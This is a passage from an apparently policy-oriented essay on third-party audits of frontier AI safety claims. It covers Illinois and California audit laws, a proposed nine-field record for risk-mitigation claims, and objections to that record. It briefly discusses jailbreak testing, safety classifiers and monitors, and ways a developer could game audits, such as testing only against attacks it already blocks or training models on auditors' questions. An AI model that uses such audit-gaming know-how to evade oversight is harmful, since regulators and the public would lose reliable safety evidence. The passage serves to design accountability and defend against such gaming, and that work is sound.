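They also want auditors to fix their criteria before seeing any results, and to attach conditions to each finding. If a finding depends on a certain model version and filter setting, it should lapse automatically when either changes. This would suit AI better than a certificate that stays valid for a year.

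In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors had already run early pilots at level 1. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but the paper gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 if investment began soon.

### Audit laws in three states

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, report whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explain every deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Even for the smallest company covered, a $1 million audit would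 cost about 0.2% of revenue.

The law does not solve the problem of vague claims. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but a company that promised only "appropriate" mitigations would be hard to fault, as in California. The act also relies on generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

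Other states have started with the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws, one to develop standards for auditors and another to create a state register and ban anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

Companies could still choose and pay their own auditors, who might then be reluctant to risk losing a client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims now rest entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. This is slightly exaggerated, because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in a White House agreement on independent assessments and asks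 who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments.

### A minimal record for one claim

The table combines these methods and proposals into a short record with nine fields, which a company could attach to any claim that it has mitigated a risk. No company or standards body has adopted these fields. The last column shows how the invented company might complete the record for its filter.

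| Field | What the company states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and harm | Who or what could cause the harm, and the unit for measuring it | Customers who misuse the model, at $50 million of damage per success |
| Quantity changed | Probability, severity, detection and response, or who bears the loss | Probability that an attempt succeeds |
| Baseline | The situation used for comparison | The same model without the filter, with a 1% success rate |
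| Size of change | An estimate with its uncertainty | Down to about 0.12%, and to no more than 0.25% with 95% confidence |
| Safeguard, coverage and date | What is running, where and since when | Filter version 3, on all conversations on the company's servers, since 1 March |
| Evidence and tester | What the test was, who ran it and who paid | Five successes in 4,200 independent attacks, by an outside laboratory that the company paid |
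| Residual risk and bearer | What remains, and who would suffer or pay | Up to $25 million a year, which the company pays |
| Acceptance criterion and decision-maker | The limit, when the company set it and who applied it | At most $30 million a year, set by the board in January and applied by the chief executive |
| Withdrawal conditions | What would make the company retract the claim | More than 240 attempts in a year, a public jailbreak that works for over a week, or any day without the filter |

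The second field shows which of the four meanings of "mitigated" a company is using. A company that has only bought insurance would have to enter "who bears the loss", so readers could see that the harm was as likely as before. A company with a monitor would enter "detection and response" and then state how much loss the response prevents.

The date and coverage come from the idea that a layer should get credit only where it works and inspectors can test it. The last field is modeled on Brundage and colleagues' rule that findings should expire. One of its conditions can be calculated from the others. With 240 attempts and a 0.25% success rate, the company could expect 0.6 successes, or $30 million of damage, which is exactly its limit.

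The record describes one safeguard against one threat. A company with ten safeguards would also need a record for all of them in combination.

### The record for two real claims

The next table applies the record to Sam Altman's October 2025 post on mental health and Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its ASL-3 protections. A blank means the company gave no clear answer when it made the claim.

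| Field | Altman, October 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and harm | "Serious mental health issues" among ChatGPT users | Misuse of Claude Opus 4 for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and theft of its weights |
| Quantity changed | | Probability of misuse and of theft |
| Baseline | | |
| Size of change | | |
| Safeguard, coverage and date | "New tools" | Classifiers, jailbreak monitoring and rewards for reports, plus more than 100 security controls, for the released product from 22 May 2025 |
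| Evidence and tester | | Anthropic's report and its earlier tests of the classifiers, with outside participants |
| Residual risk and bearer | | |
| Acceptance criterion and decision-maker | | The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's own policy, applied by Anthropic |
| Withdrawal conditions | | |

Altman's post supplies only two entries, both vague. The figures OpenAI published 13 days later could have filled in some of the others, but not the residual risk entry, because they measured answers rather than harm.

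The five entries for Anthropic's claim let a reader ask useful questions. For example, a reader who saw "released product" under coverage could have asked whether the classifiers also ran on other uses of the model. Anthropic may have had material for the last field that it left out of the announcement, since its policy at the time required it to specify such evidence in advance.

Leaving the size of the change blank is the most serious omission, because no one can calculate the residual risk without it. Anthropic could have entered the results of its earlier jailbreak tests and marked the probability of an attack as unknown.

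### Objections and replies

The record requires a company to give the uncertainty in an estimate as well as the estimate itself. If experts guess that a filter makes attacks ten times less likely and a company publishes only "90% reduction", readers may take the guess for a measurement. METR's example framework has space for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a forecast and the assumptions behind them, and a company could do the same here. If the invented company knew only that its filter reduced the expected loss by a factor of between 3 and 30, the remaining loss would be between about $3 million and $33 million a year. From that range, the board could see that the loss might exceed the company's limit of $30 million, which it could not see from a single estimate of $10 million.

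Companies may also learn to fill in the form without making anyone safer. A company could test its filter on attacks it already blocks, or choose a baseline that makes a small improvement look large. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The best safeguard is to let auditors choose the tests and keep them secret from the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want companies to promise not to train models on the auditors' questions. These rules would make cheating harder, but they depend on auditors who are free to displease their clients.

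Some entries, such as a detection rate or a description of a working jailbreak, could help attackers. The company can publish the type of safeguard, the date, the tester and the name of the decision-maker, and show the rest to an auditor in confidence. Companies already let outsiders examine sensitive records in secure rooms before a merger. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the test questions, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The public version should mark withheld entries so that readers do not assume the company lacks the information. Brundage and colleagues think that an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should count the refusal against the company.

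Lawyers will probably object most to the withdrawal conditions, because publishing them gives a future plaintiff a list of events to look for, while "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. However, vague assurances have not protected OpenAI from lawsuits. A dated record of the evidence would also help a company qualify for the good-faith exception in California's SB 53. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins, which would let them correct a poor record early. These arguments will not persuade companies that know their safeguards are weak. The record matters most at those companies, so the law may have to require it.

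The last objection is that the science is too immature for any of this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and says it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

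This is a strong objection to demanding a precise figure for the chance of a catastrophe, but a much weaker one to the record as a whole, because only the size of the change and the residual risk depend heavily on difficult estimates. A company doesn't need new science to state which harm it means, where a filter is running, who tested it and who decided the result was good enough. It can write "unknown" for any estimate the science can't yet support.
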